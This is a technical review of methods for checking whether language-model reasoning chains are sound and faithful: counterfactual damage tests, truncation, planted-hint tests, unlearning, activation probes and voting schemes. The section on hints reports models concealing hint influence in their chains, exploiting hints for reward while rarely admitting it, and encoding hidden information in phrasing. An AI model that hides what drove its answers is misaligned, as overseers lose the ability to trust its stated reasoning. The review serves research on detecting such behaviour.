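The measured benefit of counterfactual evaluation is small. Removing it lowered accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements, from 73.5% to 72.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo and from 78.0% to 76.9% with Claude. Removing the non-causal evaluation lowered accuracy more, to 70.2% and 76.2%. Com2Sense statements are either true or false, so restricting the evaluator to two answers changes nothing. The gain must have come from sorting the evidence, or just from answering a second time. This experiment could not show whether a well-chosen rival helps on questions with four or five options.

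### Comparing the chain with a damaged copy

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FACT-E* that a model grading its own reasoning tends to approve of it whether or not one step follows from another, which they call self-affirmation bias. They also worry about shortcuts, where the model mistakes familiarity for logic because two sentences share words or often occur together. Instead of asking the model for a grade, they have it choose between the original chain and a version with a deliberate error.

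They describe the error as an instrumental variable, a term from statistics. Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring raises marks. Keen pupils are more likely to hire a tutor and would get better marks anyway, so comparing pupils with and without tutors exaggerates the benefit. The school instead hands out vouchers for free tutoring by lottery. The vouchers raise the share of pupils with a tutor from 20% to 60% and the average mark by 2 points. If the vouchers affect marks only through tutoring, the extra 40% of pupils account for all the gain, and tutoring raised their marks by an average of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points.

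The voucher is the instrumental variable. It changes the supposed cause (tutoring), is unrelated to the hidden factor (keenness), and affects the outcome only through the cause. In FACT-E, the instrumental variable is the deliberate error, the cause is the relation between the first part of a chain and the rest, the outcome is the model's verdict on that relation, and the hidden factor is the model's bias.

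The method splits a chain of L steps at each of its L − 1 joints. At each joint, the model keeps the steps so far and writes a new continuation containing an error of a given type. There are five types:

- an operation error changes a calculation or a logical step
- a conceptual swap replaces one concept with another
- a misgeneralisation stretches a particular fact into a false rule
- reordered logic shuffles the steps
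- a contradiction conflicts with something already established

The model then picks the better of the two continuations. The score F, which Sun and colleagues call intra-chain faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the original.

A second score, C, measures whether the chain leads to the correct answer. The model judges this several times, each time with a yes or a no and a probability. C is the average of the probabilities, with each no counting as zero. The overall score is the product:

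R = F × C

A four-step version of the good nail chain could be: objects left long enough in a room take on its temperature; the nail has been there for a day; so has the spoon; therefore their temperatures are equal. The chain has three joints, so with two types of error the model writes six damaged continuations. After the first step, one of them might read "the nail has been there for a day but feels colder, so it has the lower temperature." If the model prefers the original in five of the six comparisons, F = 5/6, or about 0.83. If it judges three times whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and responds yes (0.9), yes (0.8) and no, then C = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or about 0.57. R is then about 0.47. A builder with several chains for one question would keep the one with the highest R.

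The product can hide an F that is no better than chance. A chain with F = 0.5 and C = 0.94 also scores 0.47, although a model that chose between continuations at random would give it the same F. Sun and colleagues introduce F as an estimate of an average causal effect, meaning the expected verdict on the intact chain minus the expected verdict on the damaged one. If the damage made no difference to the verdict, that effect would be 0, but the original would still win about half the comparisons. Wins minus losses, which is 0.67 in the nail example, would be a better estimate.

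### Whether the damage is a proper instrument

The comparison does remove one kind of bias, a fixed bonus b that the model adds to the score of anything it wrote itself. The model wrote both the original and the damaged continuation, so their scores are q₁ + b and q₂ + b, where q₁ and q₂ are their true qualities. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the bonus and leaves q₁ − q₂. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to grades, and the cancellation requires no instrumental variable.

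The bonus cancels only if both versions get it equally. The original is likely to be closer to the model's usual writing, because the model wrote the damaged version under an instruction to make a mistake. Misconceptions don't cancel at all. A model that confuses an object's temperature with how cold it feels will favor the continuation that makes the same mistake.

It is also unclear how strong the favouritism is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examines a related bias, in which models prefer their own answers to other models' answers. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured preference. If models' approval of their own reasoning is similar, most of it comes from an inability to tell good reasoning from bad on hard questions, and correcting for favouritism will not improve that ability.

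The damage meets the first condition on an instrument because it changes the chain. The second condition requires the damage to be unrelated to the model's bias, but the model writes the damage itself, so its blind spots will shape which errors it introduces and how obvious they are. Some of the changes may also be harmless. In the nail chain, the order of the second and third steps doesn't matter, so a "reordered" continuation could be as good as the original. A fair judge that picked it would lower the score of a sound chain.

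Sun and colleagues say the damage influences both the chain and the model's evaluation of it, which would violate the third condition. In the school example, this would be like a voucher that also made teachers mark more generously. The damage could influence the evaluation through the final answer. The prompt for writing a damaged continuation requires it to end with a final answer if the original did, so the judge can often choose by comparing the two answers and ignoring the steps.

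*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests that this danger is real. The paper took 147 problems that a small Qwen model had solved correctly and gave the model back its own steps with a conflicting wrong answer at the end. The wrong answer could override the steps, and the paper found no significant difference between chains the model had written itself and chains written in advance. The model in this experiment was producing an answer, whereas FACT-E's judge compares two continuations, but a builder should still remove the final answers before the comparison.

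The wording of the comparison prompt is another problem, because the judge is told to pick the more "logical, coherent, and fluent" continuation, although the method is meant to avoid rewarding fluency. In the printed template, the original is always Option A. If the order never varied, a judge with a slight preference for the first option would raise the score of every chain.

FACT-E also never tests the first step of a chain, because both continuations it compares share that step. A better instrument would not fix this. In a chain written for CaCo-CoT, the first step contains the explanation of the concepts. For the chain that starts from the false definition of temperature and concludes A, a damaged continuation might be "iron feels warmer, so the answer is B." The original continuation rightly wins this comparison, because it follows better from the false definition.

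Winning shows only that the original chain is better than the damaged copy. The chain that concludes the nail is colder because it conducts heat better would easily beat a copy claiming that wood is the better conductor. So F depends partly on the chain's quality, but also heavily on how crude the damage was.

Choosing between two texts is easier than finding the fault in one. Mittal and Arike tested language models as judges on reasoning chains with corrupted steps at known positions, and found that locating the bad step was substantially harder than detecting that there was one. FACT-E does not require the judge to locate the corruption, and the program already has a record of where it starts.

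### How well FACT-E selects chains

Sun and colleagues tested four models on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA, and report using 500 questions per task. The standard version of FACT-E examines every joint in the chain, and the lightweight version examines three at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for FACT-E and for two of the five methods they compared it with.

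| Model | Test | Plain chain | Self-consistency | FACT-E, lightweight | FACT-E, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH-500 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MATH-500 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CommonsenseQA | 83.8 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GSM8K | 96.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
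| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MATH-500 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | CommonsenseQA | 61.6 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 77.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 77.0 |

The standard version beats self-consistency in eight of the twelve rows but scores below a plain chain in three. Averaged over all twelve, self-consistency scores 83.7%, the standard version 84.6% and the lightweight version 84.9%. The similar results of the two versions cast some doubt on the method. If F measured a real property of a chain, the standard version should measure it better, because it examines every joint and the lightweight version examines only three. Yet each version outscores the other in six rows.

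Some of the differences are only a few questions. With GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, the standard version answered three fewer questions correctly out of 500 than a plain chain did. Most of the MATH-500 percentages fit a set of 366 questions better than one of 500 (317 correct out of 366 is 86.6%). If the set had 366 questions, the lead of nearly four points over self-consistency is 14 questions.

The methods also made unequal numbers of requests to the model. Per question, self-consistency made three, the lightweight version of FACT-E made seven, and the standard version made 3ℓ + 1 for a chain of ℓ steps, or 31 for a chain of ten. A fair comparison would have allowed self-consistency as many requests as FACT-E.

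A more serious problem is that the printed prompt for C contains a slot for the correct answer. If Sun and colleagues filled that slot from the answer key when they selected chains for the table, FACT-E had information that self-consistency lacked. The inputs they list for the selection algorithm don't include the key, so perhaps they used each chain's own answer instead. The paper doesn't make clear which they did, and anyone who wants to rely on these results should find out first.

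Individual cases show how coarse the scores can be. In one, two chains correctly convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and score 0.5992 and 0.7995. These scores are so close to three fifths and four fifths that the difference may come from one comparison in five. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower score to a "so" that introduces a conclusion without proper support. Both chains also divide 3 by 0 to find the angle, but the higher-scoring one states that the expression is undefined and gets the angle from the point's position.

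### Steps that an answer needs

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also replace a step, but then let a model continue from the replacement and check what answer it reaches. Their definitions of sufficiency and necessity come from Judea Pearl's work on causation. A chain is sufficient to the extent that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the right one. A step is necessary to the extent that replacing it with a faulty one, and regenerating everything after it, would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

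If S is the original chain, S′ is the chain with step t replaced and the rest regenerated, and y is the correct answer, the probability that the step is both necessary and sufficient is

PNS = P(A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y)

where A_S is the answer that follows from S. In practice, Yu and colleagues count a chain as sufficient if it gives the correct answer and leave it alone otherwise. If a sufficient chain always gives y, the first half of the condition is certain and PNS reduces to the probability that the altered chain fails. They estimate this by generating k altered chains and having a model V judge whether each is valid:

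PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) Σ V(S′)

The program deletes steps that score below a chosen threshold.

One step in the nail chain says the spoon has been in the room for a day. Suppose the program replaces this step five times, and the model still continues validly in four of the five because the question already states the fact. The step's PNS is then 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.5 the program removes the step. If replacing the rule about objects taking on a room's temperature leaves only one valid continuation out of five, the rule's PNS is 0.8, and the program keeps it.

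The argument needs both steps. Without the fact about the spoon, the conclusion doesn't follow from what the chain states, and a verifier given only the cited premises would reject it. A low PNS means that the model can do without a step. Removing such steps makes the chain shorter but can make it harder to check.

The definition also involves replacing a step with an incorrect one, but the program only requires the replacement to differ in meaning from the original, so the replacement may be correct. If the answer stays the same, the model may have recovered from an error or found another valid way to reach it. A question with two good solutions could therefore have no necessary steps in either.

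The chains got shorter. In one setting, with QwQ-32B-Preview writing the chains and the larger Qwen-2.5-72B replacing the steps, the average chain on GSM8K fell from 23.9 steps to 3.0, while accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.9%. On CommonsenseQA, the average fell from 17.8 steps to 7.4, and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 88.0%. But the program takes the correct answer as input, so these gains don't show how it would perform when the answer isn't known in advance.

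A better test is to use the shortened chains as examples in a prompt for new questions, and the results vary. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 93.2% to 96.2% with less than a quarter of the text, while Qwen-2.5-72B dropped from 84.0% to 81.2%.

Keeping only chains that reach the correct answer also changes what is measured. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited arithmetic problems and recorded how often a model's answer changed as it should. GLM-5.3's rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on the problems it had originally answered correctly than on all 1,000. Likewise, if estimates of how much steps matter come only from successful chains, they may not hold for the rest.

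The program can even keep a false step. The nail chain that reaches C from two false premises counts as sufficient under Yu and colleagues' measure, because its answer is correct. If most replacements for the first premise lead the model to A, that premise will also count as necessary and stay in the chain.

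## Testing whether the answer came from the written reasoning

A chain can pass every check described so far even if it had no effect on the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model first chose E, a wrong answer, for an algebra problem. When the prompt included a hint that the answer was B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B, the correct answer, and never mentioned the hint. An evaluator that reads only the second chain has no reason to reject it.

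FACT-E shows a damaged chain of reasoning to a judge. To test whether the chain produced the answer, an evaluator would instead give the altered chain, or an altered question, to the model that wrote the reasoning.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened chains of reasoning written by Claude models, inserted mistakes into them, and paraphrased them. They found that how much the chain influenced the answer varied a good deal from task to task.

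In a truncation test, the experimenter deletes everything after a chosen step and makes the model answer immediately. Suppose we cut the good nail chain after its first sentence, the rule about objects taking on a room's temperature. If the model still picks C, it didn't need the remaining steps. In the extreme version, the experimenter replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the model still gives the same answer, it didn't need the chain.

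If removing the chain doesn't change the answer, the model may have chosen the answer first and added the chain afterwards, or the chain may have been accurate but redundant. Someone who can add 17 and 26 in her head may still write out the carrying. Erasing her working won't change her answer, even though it correctly shows how she got it.

Angdembay and colleagues found evidence that redundancy matters in practice. They examined a score that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

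score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

Here T is the number of steps and a is the model's answer. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful chain. But among chains with right answers, those that human experts had labelled faithful averaged 0.230, and those labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem still reaches the answer when a step is missing, while a model that needs the text to reach its answer does not. The human labels are open to dispute, but unfaithful chains also scored higher in a second set, which the researchers had labelled by planting hints. They concede that the faithful chains in that set came from problems the models could already solve, so one would expect those answers to stay the same when a step is deleted.

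In an inserted-mistake test, the experimenter replaces a step with a false one, removes any final answer from the text, and lets the model continue. The rule in the nail chain might become "metal objects in a room stay colder than wooden ones". If the model answers A, that line influenced the answer. If it still answers C, it may have ignored the line or recovered from the mistake, as with the steps that Yu and colleagues replaced.

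Even when the answer changes, the chain may omit something important. The model that received the hint about B may have relied on every line of its derivation, but the hint may have determined which derivation it wrote.

In a paraphrase test, the experimenter rewords the chain without altering its meaning and has the reasoner answer from the new version. A changed answer suggests that the wording carried information that the meaning did not. Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a language model can encode information in the phrasing of its reasoning. Here, unlike in the other tests, an unchanged answer is the reassuring result. But a model that ignores its chain will also give an unchanged answer, so the test is informative only if truncation or an inserted mistake has shown that the answer depends on the chain.

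Sometimes a model's answer contradicts its chain. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested models that answer questions about images. They began each model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, but several models often kept the right answer while their chains asserted the opposite, so those answers can't have come from the chains' conclusions. The models that best resisted the false start also contradicted themselves most often. Selecting models for robust accuracy could therefore favor those with less informative chains. Zhao and colleagues call agreement between the chain and the answer "faithfulness", but they say it doesn't test the model's internal process.

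### Planting a hint in the question

A hint test changes the prompt rather than the chain. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged worked examples so that their answers formed a pattern, or added an answer that supposedly came from an expert. The models' answers shifted towards these cues, which their chains did not mention.

Experimenters usually ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep only the cases where the reasoner switches to the hinted answer, and a judge decides whether its chain acknowledges the hint. For example, a reasoner that answered C to the nail question might switch to A when told that a Stanford professor favours A, and defend the choice with the argument about conduction. The reasoner fails the test if its chain doesn't mention the professor. If it had stayed with C, the experimenters would have learned nothing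 about its chain from the test.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

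*Lie to Me* extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models in March 2026, with 41,832 runs on 498 multiple-choice questions from two exam-style benchmarks. Its five text hints changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain relied on the hint or only mentioned it. By this standard, the chains acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used was a weak predictor of its rate.

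| Hint | Answers moved | Chains that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

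These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* used a second classifier, which counted any chain containing certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three models. With this classifier, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A chain can mention the professor and then justify the professor's answer as if on independent grounds, and the two classifiers may well disagree about such a chain. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in *Lie to Me* and 39% in the Anthropic study. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to its more explicit hints, its broader criterion and possible changes to the model, so the two figures do not show that the model became more open about using hints.

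Some of the answers may also have moved by chance. Angdembay and colleagues kept problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one, then asked the same questions again without the hint. This time the model solved 59% of them. Chance should matter less in *Lie to Me*, which used the least variable output setting, while Angdembay and colleagues had set their model to vary its output. But *Lie to Me* ran each question only once without a hint. Its sixth hint, which reordered the options so that the target came first, moved only 186 answers. If chance moved as many under the hint about an earlier answer, it would account for more than a quarter of those 650 cases, and it would be correct for the chains in the cases due to chance not to mention the hint.

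In a rougher count by keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its final responses. An evaluator that sees only the final response will therefore miss most of the evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful, because no readable account can include every influence on an answer. With three small models, they first reproduced the usual result that at least 80% of chains failed the hint test. They then replaced the failed chains with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The answers that changed had depended on their chains, even though those chains did not mention the hint.

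Zaman and Srivastava also drew many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains from Google's Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra chains made little difference for hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers. The researchers interpret the increase for the professor hint as a sign that the chains are incomplete. But if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time, while 87% of individual chains would still omit it, and the single-chain rate is the relevant one for someone who receives only one chain.

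The disagreement is partly about what "faithfulness" means. Barez and colleagues count completeness among their criteria for it, so by their definition a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful. An auditor looking for improper influences should treat the omission as a failure whether or not it is called unfaithfulness. Someone who wants to know whether the written steps affected the answer needs one of the tests that alter the chain.

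### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Truncation removes a step from the text but leaves the knowledge behind it in the model. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduces FUR, a method that removes the knowledge instead. FUR trains the model further so that it becomes unlikely to produce a given step, with a penalty that keeps the rest of its behaviour close to the original. The model then answers the question again without writing a chain. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and a chain counts as faithful if at least one of its steps does.

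If making the model unlearn the rule about objects in a room switches its answer from C to A, the original answer relied on that rule. This test helps with the problem of redundancy. If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is truncated but changes after unlearning, that suggests the model uses the same knowledge with or without the text.

FUR applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. In most of those cases, the three-dot test will classify the chain as unfaithful because removing it leaves the answer unchanged. The two tests disagree partly by design, since the three-dot test measures whether the model needs the text and FUR measures whether it needs the knowledge that the text expresses. Zaman and Srivastava found that, of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that had failed the hint test and that FUR could examine, at least half contained a faithful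 step.

Counting a chain as faithful because of a single step is lenient. Suppose each attempt at unlearning has a 5% chance of changing the answer through unintended damage to the model. A chain of twenty irrelevant steps would then pass 64% of the time. Tutek and colleagues also report that the steps FUR identifies as important do not align well with the ones people find plausible, so reading a chain may not reveal which step was decisive.

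### Detecting unfaithful chains from the text

An outside evaluator often has only the question, the chain and the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* compares such an evaluator's verdicts with labels from two experts. The experts labelled each chain separately, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their final agreement was between 81 and 97, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but this shows only that they had settled on a common way of reading the chains.

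Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods using F1, a score that is high only if a method catches most unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. A language model judging the whole chain averaged 62 across the 16 combinations of model and question set. The inserted-mistake test averaged 45, truncation 41, paraphrase 40 and random guessing 32.

These results don't establish that reading a chain works better than experimenting on the model that wrote it, because the experts also labelled the chains by reading them, and the judge was looking for the same signs as they were. If a truncation test correctly found that a smooth, convincing chain had no effect on the answer, but the experts had labelled the chain faithful, the benchmark would count the test as wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the term "plausibility" for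 how coherent an explanation appears to people.

Shen and colleagues also say that detection is harder on knowledge-intensive questions, but their best judge's results do not clearly support this. Its average F1 was 67 on logic, 62 on questions about common misconceptions, 60 on biology and 59 on mathematics. The question sets are also hard to compare because F1 tends to be lower where unfaithful chains are rare, as they are in the mathematics set.

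Another dispute concerns wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the unfaithful chains in the released version of the benchmark ended in a wrong answer. (The counts in the original paper give 52%, and until July 2026 the documentation mixed up the codes for right and wrong answers.) The experts probably knew which answers were right, and this may have influenced their labels, so a detector could score well just by spotting mistakes.

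Angdembay and colleagues compared detectors using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that called every wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.703. GPT-4o-mini, judging the chains without the answer key, scored 0.782, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. But it scored 0.830 on chains with right answers and only 0.679 on those with wrong answers, which included most of the unfaithful chains. On wrong answers, none of the automatic measures that did not use a judge performed detectably better than chance.

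### Reading internal states

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva released BonaFide in 2026, with labels based on planted hints. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a part of it in which each question comes with a hint towards a wrong answer and every chain ends in that answer. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. This is more objective than asking experts what a model was thinking, but Zaman and Srivastava's objection applies, because the label depends only on whether the chain disclosed the hint.

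Wang and colleagues tested a detector called VERITAS on BonaFide and *FaithCoT-Bench*. They pass the question and the finished chain through an open model and record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates these numbers into the words they make the model more likely to produce. The researchers compare faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question to find words, such as "provided" and "assess", that are associated with faithful ones. VERITAS then measures how strongly the activations point towards these words, at which layers, and how this changes over the course of the chain. A simple classifier trained on labelled chains uses these measurements to classify the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

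The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of unfaithful chains a detector catches and the share of faithful chains it passes:

balanced accuracy = ½ (unfaithful chains caught + faithful chains passed)

In the BonaFide set, 87.5% of the 1,016 chains are unfaithful. A detector that labeled every chain unfaithful would have 87.5% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

| Chains | Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | VERITAS, Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, Llama-3.1-8B |
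|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.581 | 0.425 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Mathematics | 0.673 | 0.536 | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Logic | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Misconceptions | 0.571 | 0.478 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Biology | 0.444 | 0.479 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.502 | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The best competing method with Qwen3 tracks the probability of the answer through the chain, and it averaged 0.655. With Llama, the best was a classifier trained on the activations at the chain's last token, which averaged 0.644. Wang and colleagues report the best-scoring combination of VERITAS's features, so VERITAS's lead looks somewhat larger than it would if they had fixed the combination in advance.

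The comparison with the judges doesn't show that the text lacks the necessary information. On BonaFide, the judge only had to read the chain and decide whether it disclosed the hint, so scores of 0.581 and 0.425 mean that these two small models read poorly. The judges also worked from a prompt alone, while VERITAS learned from labelled examples. A stronger judge, or a text classifier trained on the same labels, would have made the comparison fairer.

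GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and other models wrote the chains, but VERITAS used activations from Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the finished text. Except where Llama-3.1-8B had written the chain itself, VERITAS measured how one model responds to another model's writing, so it is misleading to say that it reads the reasoner's computation. It is better understood as a trained method for analyzing text through a second model's activations. It can pick up subtle signs in the text, but it cannot reveal a hidden influence that left no trace there.

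Angdembay and colleagues fed each chain back to the model that had written it and trained classifiers on the model's activations. On chains with wrong answers, the Llama classifier reached an AUROC of 0.67, while the Qwen classifier found no reliable signal. On chains with right answers, only the Qwen classifier found a reliable signal. The Llama classifier and the GPT-4o-mini judge gave almost unrelated scores on the wrong answers, and combining them worked slightly better than using the judge alone. This suggests that activations contain information the judge misses, but the evidence comes from only 144 chains.

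*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) avoids human labels by comparing activations with changes in behaviour. One experiment removed an article from the input of a forecasting model. In 107 cases, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. A classifier trained on the model's activations matched the direction of the change in 78.5% of them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

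### Choosing between the text and the model

An evaluator that sees only the text can check whether the reasoning is sound, look for contradictions between the chain and the answer, and notice when a chain ignores a suspicious cue in the prompt, but it can't certify that the chain is faithful. Suppose a detector catches 75% of unfaithful chains and passes 75% of faithful ones, and that 100 chains in 1,000 are unfaithful. It will flag 75 unfaithful chains and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flags will be false alarms. It will also miss 25 unfaithful chains. Such a detector could help choose chains for closer inspection, but its results shouldn't be the only basis for trusting a chain.

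If the builder suspects a particular influence and can send questions to the reasoner, a much better test is to change that influence and ask again. For example, if the prompt for the nail question contains five solved examples that all have the answer C, the builder can shuffle the examples' options. A changed answer would show that the pattern influenced the model, whether or not the chain mentioned it. Answers can also change by chance, so the builder should run both versions several times. This test works even when the model's chain is hidden, but it finds only the influences that someone thinks to test.

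Truncating a model's reasoning or inserting mistakes into it requires the ability to edit the reasoning before the model answers, which the provider of a closed model may not allow. Unlearning and classifiers that read the reasoner's activations require access to the weights. In practice, these checks are for model developers and for users of open models, and they are needed only for claims about how the model reached its answer.

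## Turning several verdicts into one answer

Each check described so far ends in a verdict on one chain. A system with several reasoners has several chains, whose answers may differ, and it still has to return one answer. CaCo-CoT takes a vote, checks the winner and, if the two conflict, starts again:

1. Several reasoners answer the question in parallel, without seeing one another's work.
2. The program finds the most common answer and the share of reasoners that gave it.
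3. If that share passes a threshold, such as 50%, the program picks at random one of the chains that reached the answer. The evaluator checks its steps, tests its answer against a rival and then gives an answer of its own. If the two answers match, the program returns that answer.
4. If no answer passes the threshold, the evaluator checks one chain for each of the k most common answers. If a majority of the evaluator's own answers agree, the program returns that answer.
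5. If neither route produces agreement, the program starts a new round. At a depth limit it stops and returns the evaluator's answer, even if the reasoners disagree with it.

The 2025 version sets k to 2 and the depth limit to 4.

Suppose three reasoners answer B, B and C. B has two thirds of the votes, so the program picks one of the two chains for B, and the evaluator tests it against C. If the evaluator also answers B, the program returns B after four calls to a model. If the evaluator answers C, a new round begins.

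This time the reasoners answer A, B and C. No answer has a majority, so the program has to choose two of the three, and the pseudo-code doesn't specify how to break the tie. Suppose it chooses A and B. If the evaluator upholds both chains, its answers are A and B, which still gives no majority, so a third round follows. If it rejects both in favour of C, the program returns C, although the evaluator hasn't checked the chain for C. With k = 2 and a strict majority, the program can return an answer at this step only if the evaluator rejects at least one of the two chains.

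### Gaps in the pseudo-code

The pseudo-code takes rivals only from the reasoners' own answers, so if all three vote for B, there is nothing to test B against. A test would be especially useful then, because there is no disagreement to signal a mistake. Tang and colleagues seem to have used a more sensible method in practice. In their dictionary example, both reasoners chose "guess", but the evaluator tested "glow", which neither had proposed. A builder should likewise take rivals from the question's own options.

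The threshold causes a problem when there are only two reasoners and they disagree. The 2023 pseudo-code requires a share above 50%, so a split between A and B is not a consensus, and the evaluator checks both chains. The 2025 pseudo-code requires at least 50%, so the same split counts as a consensus for whichever answer the program happens to rank first, and the evaluator checks only the chain for that answer. The text accompanying the 2025 pseudo-code still says the share must exceed the threshold. In the example about Emma's memory card, two reasoners disagreed and the evaluator checked both chains, which fits the stricter rule.

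The choice of rule matters because the main experiments used two reasoners. Under the stricter rule, two reasoners form a consensus only when they agree, and the pool then contains no rival. Under the looser rule, one reasoner can form a "consensus" alone. Other papers also differ on the threshold. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), which compares seven decision rules for groups of models, defines a majority as more than 50%, while *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) requires only 50%.

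### What another round adds

In CaCo-CoT's pseudo-code, a new round gives the reasoners only the question and the settings, without the evaluator's objections. They answer again, and the program repeats this until a majority and the evaluator agree.

On any one question, this changes the odds of a right answer in a predictable way:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

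Suppose that, because of a common misconception, reasoners give the wrong answer, A, to the nail question in 80% of rounds and the right answer, C, in the other 20%. The evaluator accepts C 90% of the time and A 50% of the time. Each round then has a 0.18 probability of ending in the right answer and a 0.40 probability of ending in the wrong one. Otherwise, the system runs another round. With enough rounds, the system is right 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40) = 31% of the time. That is better than 20%, but to be right half the time, the system would need an evaluator that accepts right answers four times as often as wrong ones.

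This happened with the memory card question. In the first round, the evaluator endorsed both of the contradictory chains. In the second, both reasoners answered B, the evaluator accepted it, and the program returned the wrong answer.

If the rounds run out, the evaluator decides alone. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably pick the best chain when the agents remain inconsistent. *L-MAD* (2026), which tests debates between models on legal questions, instead requires unanimity at first, then accepts a two-thirds majority at the turn limit. This keeps the decision with the group, which is preferable if the evaluator is no more reliable than the other models.

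### CaCo-CoT's results

The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 2, and the 2025 version also uses Qwen1.5-32B, an open model. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the breakdown of the gains is still instructive.

Tang and colleagues tested the scheme on 2,224 text-only school questions from ScienceQA, commonsense statements from Com2Sense, and yes-or-no questions from BoolQ without their usual Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage of right answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. CaCo-CoT used two reasoners and an evaluator, and self-consistency used ten chains.

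| Model | Test | Direct answer | Plain chain | Self-consistency | CaCo-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ScienceQA | 79.3 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
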